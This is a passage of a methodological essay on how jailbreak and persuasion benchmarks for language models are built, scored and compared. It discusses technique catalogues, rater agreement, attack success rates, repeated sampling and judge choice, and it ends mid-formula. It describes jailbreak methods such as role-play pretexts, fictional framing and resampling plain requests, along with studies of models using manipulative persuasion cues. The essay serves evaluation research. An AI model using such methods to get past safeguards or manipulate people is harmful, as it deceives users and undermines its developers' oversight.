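# Do jailbreak and persuasion benchmarks measure capability or memorised techniques?

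## What these benchmarks are and what "capability" could mean

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that researchers use to compare computer systems. Many current benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, and a jailbreak benchmark counts how often such inputs work. A persuasion benchmark measures how far a model can change what someone believes or does.

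Jailbreak and persuasion benchmarks both make heavy use of techniques, which are named, reusable ways of persuading someone or phrasing a request, such as the appeal to authority ("most doctors recommend it"). Researchers collect techniques in catalogues that define each one, and use them to write test items or to label what a model wrote. A system that scores high may have picked a technique because it fitted the listener and the situation, or it may have repeated one that usually works. The two would look alike on most tests, but they support quite different predictions about what the system will do next.

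### What each test measures

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Researchers observe only the answers and infer the reasoning from them.

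A jailbreak benchmark has the same parts. Suppose a company trains a tutoring chatbot to give hints on homework but never the finished answer. A pupil asks for the answer and the chatbot refuses. He then writes that he is a teacher preparing an answer key, and the chatbot gives him the answer. His second message is a jailbreak. To turn this into a benchmark, a researcher could wrap 200 homework requests in the teacher story and have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decide each time whether the chatbot gave the answer. If it gave the answer 60 times, the attack success rate is 30%.

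*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is a good example of how to measure persuasion. Participants rate their view on a topic from 0 to 100, chat with a language model that argues for one side, and rate their view again. A control group instead reads information cards that are also slanted towards one side. In an invented example, the topic is whether a town should close its market square to cars. If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 among those who chatted and from 40 to 47 among those who read the cards, only 8 of the 15 points are attributed to the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to act on their final view, once by a commitment in principle and once with money, because people can change a rating without meaning much by it.

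Three properties are easily confused. Resistance to jailbreaks is how reliably a model keeps refusing when someone disguises or argues for a request. Dangerous knowledge is whether the answers it does give contain correct, usable information that could help someone do harm. Persuasiveness is how much its words influence a listener. The first two can vary independently. One version of the tutoring chatbot might refuse every disguised request although it could solve all the problems, while another might give in at once and supply wrong answers. Calling either version "safe" or "unsafe" hides this difference. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) often aim to measure things with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness".

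The model under test also receives the message in a jailbreak test but writes it in a persuasion test. In both cases, the score depends on the sender and the recipient. A high attack success rate can mean a skilled attacker or a weak target, and a large shift in opinion can mean a skilled persuader or an easily persuaded listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suspect that high scores on existing persuasion benchmarks may reveal much about how vulnerable people are and little about whether the model understands them.

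### Capability, propensity and construct validity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it either way. The tutoring chatbot can solve the homework problem but has a propensity to withhold the solution, and the pupil's story about being a teacher works by overcoming that propensity. Jailbreak resistance therefore depends mostly on propensity, while dangerous knowledge is mostly a capability. The two overlap, though, because a model needs some skill to recognise a disguised forbidden request.

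The usual mathematics of testing was built for capabilities. In the simplest form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, the chance of success on an item depends on the gap between a person's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

In item response theory, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises that chance to about 73%, two units raise it to about 88%, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity, however, can be too weak or too strong for the situation, as when a card player takes too little risk when she is behind and too much when she is ahead. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends these S-shaped curves to propensities and tests the extension on four: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism,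 the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities produced predictable differences in performance. So when one model outscores another on a persuasion test, it may be more willing to push rather than more skilled.

The instructions researchers give a model partly determine whether they measure what it can do or what it does unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal under two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative cues, meaning tactics that bypass a person's reasoning. In the other, they told it only not to deceive or invent misinformation. The second condition comes closer to showing what the model does unprompted, though the hidden goal still influences it. The researchers measured propensity by counting the cues and efficacy by the change in people's beliefs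 and behaviour, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so the finding may not hold for other models, but it suggests that counting techniques in a transcript is an unreliable way to measure persuasive power.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Bean and colleagues describe work by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that a model's best results came from answers it rarely produced. If the researchers had tried each task only once, they would probably have underestimated what the model could do.

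Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A persuasion score has construct validity to the extent that a higher score is good evidence of greater persuasive ability, rather than of easily persuaded listeners or familiar test items. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence on construct validity.

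### Three levels of knowing a technique

A person can know the appeal to authority in several ways. She may be able to define it, recognise it in an advertisement, or write a good one. She may also know when and with whom to use it, for example that it helps with a listener who trusts doctors but backfires with one who thinks doctors are in the pay of drug companies.

Educational psychologists call these declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge. The third term comes from a 1983 paper on children's reading by Paris, Lipson and Wixson, who thought the first two were insufficient to explain why some children read strategically and others do not. Conditional knowledge, they wrote, "includes knowing when and why to apply various actions" (quoted in Wiggins, *Why Students Don’t Always Transfer What They Seem To Understand*). Their example is skimming. A child who reads only some of the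 words on a page may be previewing the text on purpose, which is a strategy, or may be doing so because of hard words, poor eye tracking or laziness. An observer who sees only which words the child read cannot tell these apart.

*Definitions, Underpinnings, and Benefits*, a guide from the American Society for Cell Biology, describes all three levels for one study technique, retrieval practice, in which students recall material from memory instead of rereading it. Declarative knowledge is knowing that recall boosts learning more than rereading does. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do it. Conditional knowledge is knowing that practice tests help after a long delay but not immediately afterwards. A student who had only ever taken delayed exams could not show that she knew when the technique fails.

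Each level of knowledge requires different evidence when researchers test a language model. They can check declarative knowledge by asking for a definition, and procedural knowledge by asking for an example and having someone judge it. Conditional knowledge shows only across situations that call for different techniques, when the model switches technique as it should. Moore and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet. A persuader who finds out whether the person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking can argue accordingly. But if every listener in the test cares about animals, a persuader who always talks about animals will seem as perceptive as one who asked.

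A higher level does not require the ones below it. A child who knows which grandparent to ask for sweets, and in what tone, has conditional knowledge of a technique she could not name. Similarly, a model might define a technique well but use it badly, or the reverse.

### A salesperson with one line

Suppose a bicycle salesperson tells every customer that the bicycle needs hardly any upkeep. Of every 100 customers in her town, 70 care most about upkeep and buy, while the other 30 want speed and leave. Her colleague asks customers what they want, then talks about upkeep or speed to match. He is less polished and sells to 70% of each group. After 100 customers, each salesperson has sold 70 bicycles.

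The owner cannot tell the two salespeople apart by their total sales. A recording of one successful sale to a customer who wanted low upkeep would not help either, because both salespeople rightly say much the same thing to that customer. She can instead break down the sales by type of customer, which gives 70 and 0 for the first salesperson and 49 and 21 for her colleague. She can also send them both to a town where the proportions of customers are reversed, where the first salesperson will sell 30 bicycles and her colleague 70 again.

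A saleswoman who repeats one familiar line, whatever the customer or situation, is using a memorised technique. A salesman with two speeches chooses the one that fits the customer. Both may have rehearsed their words equally well, but he might have said something different to a different customer. A record of a correct output can't show this, because it covers only the sale that took place.

*Pseudointelligence* (2023) formalises this kind of problem. An evaluator sends queries and tries to tell whether the answers come from a model or from the true capability, which the paper represents as a source of acceptable answers to each query. The model is "pseudointelligent" with respect to that evaluator if, with high probability, the evaluator will fail to tell the two apart. Whether a model passes therefore depends on the range of queries as well as on the model. An owner who only sends in customers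 from the first town, and only counts sales, cannot distinguish the salesperson with one line from the one who asks, but an owner who can vary the customers can do so easily.

Moore and colleagues point out that when a model talks freely with a person in a persuasion test and the person's opinion shifts, the model may have worked out what the person knows and values, used memorised arguments or stock rhetoric, or told the person facts that were new to them. The shift alone can't distinguish between these explanations unless the experimenters control what the model can find out about the person.

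### Two readings of success

On one reading, a system has the capability if it succeeds, however it does so. The salesperson with one line still sells 70 bicycles. If a chatbot talks a thousand people out of a vaccine with one stock argument, they are unvaccinated whether or not the argument was tailored to them. Nobody holds people to a stricter standard either. Moore and colleagues think that much everyday persuasion, by humans as well as by models, may rely on rehearsed general-purpose arguments, and that a persuader of this sort can do very well. The case is stronger for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, and a phrasing that needs no skill is easier to pass on.

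On the other reading, a capability carries over to listeners and situations the system has not met. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone can sell or do arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers state what does not count as the property they want to measure, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. One reason to do so is that memorised answers can raise scores. When researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, scores fell significantly, probably because some of the original questions were in the training data. A jailbreak that depends on one phrasing is fragile in a similar way, since the developer can train the model to refuse that phrasing.

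Both readings have a problem. If success is the capability, then the capability belongs to a system together with a particular audience, and a score is weak evidence of how the system would do with another. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, found that their results differed between participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and between public policy, finance and health. If capability requires success to carry over to new listeners or situations, researchers have to name those listeners or situations in advance. Otherwise a critic could keep proposing stranger customers and deny that anybody has ever had the ability to sell, since no salesperson succeeds everywhere.

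Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the score is for. If a company wants to know how many of its current users a model could mislead this month, it can take the success rate at face value, provided the people in the test resemble those users. But the score doesn't show that the model adapts its arguments to its listeners, or that it would still succeed after they had learned to recognise the argument it uses most. Those claims need a test in which the conditions change.

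## Catalogues of techniques and what their labels show

Researchers often have transcripts of persuasion but cannot rerun the conversations with different listeners. They can still mark which techniques occur in the transcripts, though the results depend partly on the catalogue of techniques they use.

### How researchers build a catalogue

Many catalogues start from older theory. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces the practice back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which divides the means of persuasion into logos (the argument), pathos (the listener's emotions) and ethos (the speaker's character). In 1937 the US-based Institute for Propaganda Analysis published a list of seven propaganda devices. The psychologist Robert Cialdini later described principles such as reciprocity (people return favours), social proof (people do what others do), scarcity, liking and authority. According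 to *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019), one early project used categories of this kind to label transcripts of hostage negotiations.

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) built a catalogue of persuasion strategies to label 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. They compiled 45 candidate strategies from Cialdini's work, a 1967 list by the sociologists Marwell and Schmitt, and other sources. A trial run showed that several overlapped, such as moral appeals and appeals to values, so they merged and refined the list to 41 strategies in 11 categories. They gave each strategy a definition, typical markers and rules for doubtful cases. A model then labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns and never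 used five of the 41 strategies.

Other researchers derive their categories from texts. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. A language model described the persuasion tactics in each claim, producing 28,000 codes, which two researchers consolidated into 48 strategies and then 13 groups. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, worked similarly on replies from a Reddit debating forum and reduced more than 1,700 phrases to ten categories. This approach probably still depends on existing theory. The coding model's training data presumably included textbooks on persuasion, and names such as "appeal to authority" and "strawman argument" come from those textbooks.

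Merging strategies into groups involves judgement that affects the numbers. Guo and colleagues put cherry-picking (selecting only the facts that support a claim) under Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency, because it exploits people's wish to stay consistent with what they already believe. That group appears in 26.6% of claims, but its other strategies add up to less than 8%. Guo and colleagues could as easily have put cherry-picking under manipulating information, another of their 13 groups, which would have made commitment and consistency look rare in misinformation instead of common.

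### What different catalogues contain

The most widely cited propaganda list had 18 techniques in 2019. SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams attempt the same language task, has since extended it. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) used 22 techniques, the 2023 competition used 23, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses 25, in six broad groups. The table compares the 2023 version with two others.

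| Catalogue | Starting point | Size | Texts it labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2023 | Earlier propaganda lists | 23 techniques in 6 groups | News articles |
| Petrova and colleagues | Cialdini; Marwell and Schmitt | 41 strategies in 11 categories | Conversations about donating |
| Guo and colleagues | Fact-checked claims | 48 strategies in 13 groups | Single claims, mostly false or misleading |

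Guo and colleagues matched the 23 SemEval-2023 techniques to their own. Thirteen of the 23 had a direct counterpart, 7 had a partial one and 3 had none. Those 3 were the red herring, the appeal to hypocrisy and the conversation killer (a phrase that shuts down discussion). Their own techniques matched the SemEval list much less well. It has nothing for cherry-picking, misleading statistics or fabrication, because it describes rhetoric in news, and rhetoric need not be false.

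Their own catalogue has a gap too. It lacks reciprocity, probably because returning a favour takes an exchange and their texts are single claims. Petrova and colleagues, who studied conversations, found reciprocity in 72 of them. So if a persuader never seems to use reciprocity, that may be because the catalogue has no label for it.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) brought to jailbreak tests a catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques in 15 families, drawn from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. Other researchers have widely reused the catalogue, sometimes with changes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) splits one technique, "exploiting weakness", into three, for a total of 42. The number of techniques a system is counted as using therefore depends partly on how finely the catalogue divides them.

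### Whether two raters give the same label

Suppose two raters each read 1,000 messages and mark an appeal to authority in 100 of them. They agree on 850 messages, or 85%, which sounds good. But most messages contain no appeal to authority, so two people who marked 100 messages at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark the same message in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases and both would leave it unmarked in 90% × 90% = 81%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

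κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example only 25 messages were marked by both raters, so each rater left unmarked three quarters of the messages the other marked. Both would still report that appeals to authority occur in 10% of messages, although they mostly disagree about which messages contain them.

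Petrova and colleagues had three language models label the donation conversations, and agreement between pairs of models (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. All three chose the same label for only 34.1% of turns. One model found attempts to induce guilt in 104 conversations, and the others found them in 35 and 36. All three found such attempts in only 16 conversations.

Human raters also disagree. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on influence in teenagers' communication, kappa was 0.414 for how far a text contained influence. When two raters labelled the techniques, the labels they shared made up only about 36% of all the labels either gave. Raters agreed far better on whether the target had complied (0.914), although they often marked that question as too hard to assess. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* reported moderate to substantial agreement, but it compared each annotator with the final consolidated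 labels, which presumably drew on that annotator's own work.

Agreement scores are lowest for rare techniques, because raters have few examples to practise on and a handful of disagreements can sharply lower the score. Most techniques in a catalogue are rare. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) reports that loaded language made up 22% of the labels in the SemEval-2023 training data, while many techniques made up 2% or 3%. The study dropped 7 of the 23 techniques because each made up less than 2%.

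### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, applied the 40-technique catalogue from the 2024 jailbreak study to ordinary conversations. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated things, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model playing the user asked the question and continued in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Five models answered, under either a minimal instruction or an instruction to be persuasive. The 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two instructions produced 6,000 conversations. The researchers generated the two sides separately so that instructing the user to argue couldn't make the answering model argumentative too.

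Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, then labelled each answer with up to three techniques. It also labelled 372 comments that people had written under the original posts.

The models were not told to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 turns contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns and 22.6% of the comments. Models also used more framing, which means presenting information to steer how the reader interprets it. People more often appealed to negative emotions (by 10.3 percentage points) and to the testimony of non-experts (by 7.8), and only people made threats.

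The catalogue defines logical appeal as any use of logic or reasoning to influence somebody. One of the questions was why more people today have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Any decent answer reasons about causes, and a rater could call that a logical appeal whether or not the answer pushes the reader towards anything. The 99.96% figure therefore does not show that models try to change people's minds in almost every turn. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that finding a technique in a message does not make the message persuasive.

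The labels are also noisy. Two experts labelled 53 of the models' answers and discussed their disagreements. Their kappa was then 0.847 with every decision weighted equally but 0.597 with every technique weighted equally, which suggests they agreed more on the common techniques. Gemini's labels had a precision of 58.3% against the experts' labels, so roughly four in ten had no support from either expert. A looser measure usually counts a text as correct if any of the three labels is correct. On that measure, Gemini scored 98.1% on the models' answers but only 73.3% on the human comments, so it may have missed some of the techniques people used. Errors of this size probably don't explain a gap of 46 points in logical appeal, but they might explain a gap of 8 points in testimony.

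When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeal rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 points. Questions that invite users to reflect for themselves fell by 17.6 points to 3.7% of turns. So the models mostly did more of what they already did. A persuader repeating a familiar technique would behave like this, but so would a skilled one with good reason to think logic works best.

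### The central and peripheral routes

Poungpeth and colleagues interpret the difference between models and people using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of two routes to persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. On the central route, the listener thinks through the arguments and judges them on their merits. On the peripheral route, the listener pays little attention to the arguments and relies on cues such as the speaker's charm or the number of people who agree. Poungpeth and colleagues place the models' logic and evidence on the central route and people's appeals to emotion and social pressure on the peripheral one.

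The route, however, depends on the listener as well as the text. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug cut deaths by 31%. The patient may ask what the comparison group was, or just feel that anyone with such exact figures must know what they are talking about. A rater would mark both cases as evidence-based persuasion, although only the patient who asks about the comparison is on the central route. Guo and colleagues call the second use of statistics "specificity", which they define as detail that creates an impression of thorough research. The audit used simulated users and did not record whether anyone's beliefs changed, so it shows only that models write the kind of message that the central route requires.

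### Whether labels help to predict winning arguments

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,263 pairs of replies from this forum. Both replies in a pair come from the same discussion and have similar wording, but only one won a delta. The task is to pick the winner, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

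Their method uses the six broad SemEval groups: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in some way, and manipulative wording. For each group, a language model analyses each reply in writing, then rates it from 1 to 10. A small neural network trained on 2,746 of the pairs turns the ratings for both replies into a prediction.

Across five language models, this method picked the winner in 61.3% to 64.5% of the 807 test pairs. When the same models rated each reply after seeing the original post, they got 59.0% to 62.0%. Individual models gained 1.1 to 5.6 points from the method. Chance can shift accuracy on 807 pairs by about three points in either direction, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that the method helps.

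Labruna and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from longer prompts. They wrote six general prompts that didn't mention strategies and were at least as long as the strategy prompts, then averaged the six ratings. Accuracy was 57.5% to 60.6% on the four models tested, below the strategy method on all four. Naming the strategies therefore seems to help, but part of the gain comes from training the network. A plain average of the six strategy ratings reached 60.6% to 62.8%, and for Gemini 1.5 it did worse than the simple rating.

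This result is also hard to use as evidence about techniques, because the model was prompted to rate how persuasive the reply is, given the analysis, rather than how much of the strategy it contains. The six numbers are therefore six ratings of the same reply's persuasiveness from different angles. The study suggests that a model judges arguments slightly better when it considers strategies, but it doesn't show which techniques win.

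Freeborn and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they marked each of their ten categories as present or absent in replies from the same forum. Concessions were the strongest predictor of a delta, followed by empathy. Logic and evidence, which models favoured in the audit, were a slight negative predictor. But Freeborn and colleagues warn that their label for logic and evidence may also cover replies that mention evidence without using it effectively.

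### Choice, fit and cause

When raters agree well, their labels can show which techniques occur in a set of texts and how often. Researchers need other evidence to determine whether a technique caused an effect, whether it suited the listener, or why the persuader chose it.

The donation conversations show that a technique's label can mislead about causes. Of the conversations with an attempt to induce guilt, 32.7% ended in a donation, against 56.0% of the others. Guilt may put people off, or persuaders may turn to it when they sense a refusal coming. Petrova and colleagues found that 45.9% of listeners donated when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, and 15.6% when it first appeared late. This fits the second explanation, although early guilt also did somewhat worse than none. The strategy categories explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated, and adding the listeners'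 mood and interest during the conversation raised this to about 8%. Experiments that assign techniques at random, covered in a later section, can better identify causes.

The same message can persuade one person and fail with another, which is a separate problem for technique labels. In *PVP* (2025), a dataset of persuasive images, viewers rated how persuasive each image was, and their average agreement was no better than chance (a multi-rater kappa of −0.027). Raters could agree perfectly that an image appeals to fear without knowing whether it would persuade a particular viewer.

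Comparing labels across situations comes closest to providing evidence of how models choose techniques. In the audit, models offered encouragement in 53.1% of turns about mental health, against 19.6% overall. Their techniques varied much less with the user's style, though they paid more compliments to users who told anecdotes. The shift by topic could mean that the models recognised what a distressed person needs. It could also mean that mental health advice in their training data is full of encouragement and the models reproduced it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed users with the same problem but different needs, such as one who wanted comfort and another who had asked three times for the name of a clinic.

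## How a jailbreak success rate is counted and judged

Jailbreak benchmarks record whether each message worked, which a message's label does not show. Researchers sum up the results as an attack success rate and compare rates to conclude that one model is safer than another, or that one kind of jailbreak is stronger. These conclusions depend on how many tries each request got, who judged the replies and what the judge looked for.

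### What the rate is a share of

In the tutoring example, the researcher tried each of 200 homework requests once, got 60 finished answers and reported a 30% success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four choices behind any such rate. The success criterion defines which replies count as undesirable, here those that contain the finished answer. The distribution of requests specifies which requests matter and how common each one is, here the homework questions pupils send. The conditions include what the attacker knows, can change and can spend. A pupil can type messages but can't alter the chatbot's settings. Aggregation turns the results of single tries into one verdict per request, for example by counting a request as a success if any of ten tries worked.

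Together the four choices define a probability that nobody can observe directly, so the researcher has to estimate it. She uses her 200 requests as a sample of everything pupils might ask, and her judge's verdicts as an approximation of the success criterion. The rate is usually a share of requests rather than of attempts. If a request gets ten tries and one works, most studies count one success out of one request.

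Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, but the researchers counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three for the old. The comparison would be misleading however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a good estimate of its own probability. Even a good estimate is useless if the criterion is silly. For example, a researcher who defined an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" could count such replies perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

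Poorly chosen requests can make a jailbreak success rate invalid regardless of how the replies are judged. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written as violations of large providers' usage policies. The models Chu and colleagues tested had answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak, and over 80% in some categories. Many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could help with something, so a polite "yes" might count as a successful jailbreak.

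Success rates also differ in whether the attacker has already practised on the requests. A researcher may try many phrasings on 200 requests and report the success rate of the best one on those same 200. That rate partly reflects luck and fit to those requests, so it will probably fall on new ones. Other researchers choose their phrasings using one set of requests and count successes on another. Papers call both figures "attack success rate", but only the second is evidence that a phrasing works on new requests.

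### Repeated tries

If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 392 replies to each request, let a scoring model pick the most promising, and counted the request as a success if that reply passed. For a rival method, they collected one reply per request. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival on the same model, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the 89% measures whether an attack ever works in 392 tries, while the 31% measures whether it works in a single try, so the comparison fails the requirement of conceptual coherence. An attempt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392).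 Huang's method may still be better, but this comparison can't show that it is.

Huang's team had varied the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, and argued that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of that experiment. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every temperature, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

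An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that at a low temperature two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The average success rate for a single try is 20%, and after 49 tries only those two requests have succeeded. At a higher temperature, each of the ten requests succeeds 20% of the time. The average for a single try is still 20%, but after 49 tries all ten will almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

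Repeating a plain request many times can succeed almost as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, an older open model, with about 50 tries per request, and 31% for the plain requests with one try. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, they got 83%. They used a different judge, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, although they expected the judges to mostly agree. Repeating an unaltered request involves no technique, memorised or well chosen, so a jailbreak's success rate over many tries is evidence about the technique only to the extent that it exceeds the rate for the same number of plain repetitions.

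Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half succeeded according to the strictest of their three judges. One author read the replies and put the figure at about 42%, though by informal, subjective criteria. So one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse that request.

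The number and arrangement of tries can also change which jailbreak looks best. In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight published classes of jailbreak on three small open models, using the same 50 requests. On one model, Vicuna-7B, a class that places requests in fictional scenes succeeded on 32% of requests with one try each, and a class that keeps rewording requests succeeded on 64% with up to 25 tries each. When the researchers allowed each class at most five candidate replies per request, the fictional class rose to 66% and the rewording class fell to 16%.

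A benchmark that had used only one of these arrangements would have reported a clear winner. The experiment doesn't show which class is stronger, because the rewording class also lost four of its five separate starting points and would have explored fewer wordings. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap that moves from 32 points in one direction to 50 in the other.

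### Mean, best and combined rates

Many attacks come in several versions, but papers often report results for only a few. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that researchers should report three rates: the mean success rate across all versions tested, the success rate of the most successful version, and union coverage, which is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds.

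Two published attack families, PAIR and bijection learning, were tested on 100 requests. PAIR had nine versions, which combined three templates for persuasive messages (role play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority) with one, two or three rounds of revision. Bijection learning had 36 versions.

| Attack family and target model | Versions | Mean rate | Best rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
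| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues also measure how far the best version's success rate is above the mean, using (best − mean) / best. This is 0 if all versions do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7) / 69 ≈ 0.42, and for bijection learning on the same model it is about 0.80. A paper that reported only the best rates, 69% and 81%, would make bijection learning look like the stronger attack, although a person who picked a version at random would do much better on average with PAIR.

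The combined rate measures how many requests are exposed to a persistent attacker, while the mean measures how an attack usually performs. The combined rate cannot fall as researchers add versions, so it is hard to use for comparing a family of nine versions with one of 36.

The gap between the best single template's success rate and the combined rate matters most for the question of technique. With three rounds of revision on Mistral-7B, the authority template succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other. If each template suits certain requests, an attacker who could tell in advance which to use would gain up to 19 percentage points over one who always appealed to authority.

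An attack that uses three templates gets three tries at each request. The templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been independent, the three together would have covered 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%. The actual figure was 88%, probably because some requests were hard for all three. With a single round of revision, the same calculation gives about 49%, and the observed figure was 48%. So the combined rates are not evidence that particular templates suit particular requests. To test that, researchers would have to compare the three templates with three tries of the best one.

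### How the judge changes the rate

Nguyen and colleagues scored their replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies gives each reply a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to judge whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives average success rates over three target models for three of the eight classes and for all eight together.

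| Class of jailbreak | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight classes | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation class ranked first of the eight classes under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies selected for this class and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, although the attacker has learned nothing.

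The trained classifier found many more successes than the Qwen3 judge in the translation class but none among the 150 fictional scenes, where Qwen3 found 56, so the two judges differ in more than overall strictness. The classifier may have scored harmful content inside a story too low, or Qwen3 may have scored it too high. Nobody can tell which judge was wrong without independent human labels for the replies.

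The row for persuasion techniques is the most relevant to the catalogues in the previous section, because these jailbreaks use five techniques from the 2024 study that introduced the 40-technique catalogue. Of the eight classes, they are among the least successful according to the classifier but the most successful according to Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive messages, so it was not a fully independent judge of the replies. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody has checked how accurate Qwen3-30B is under these instructions.

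Even an accurate judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true share of successes. A judge recognises a share TPR of the true successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). On average it will report

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

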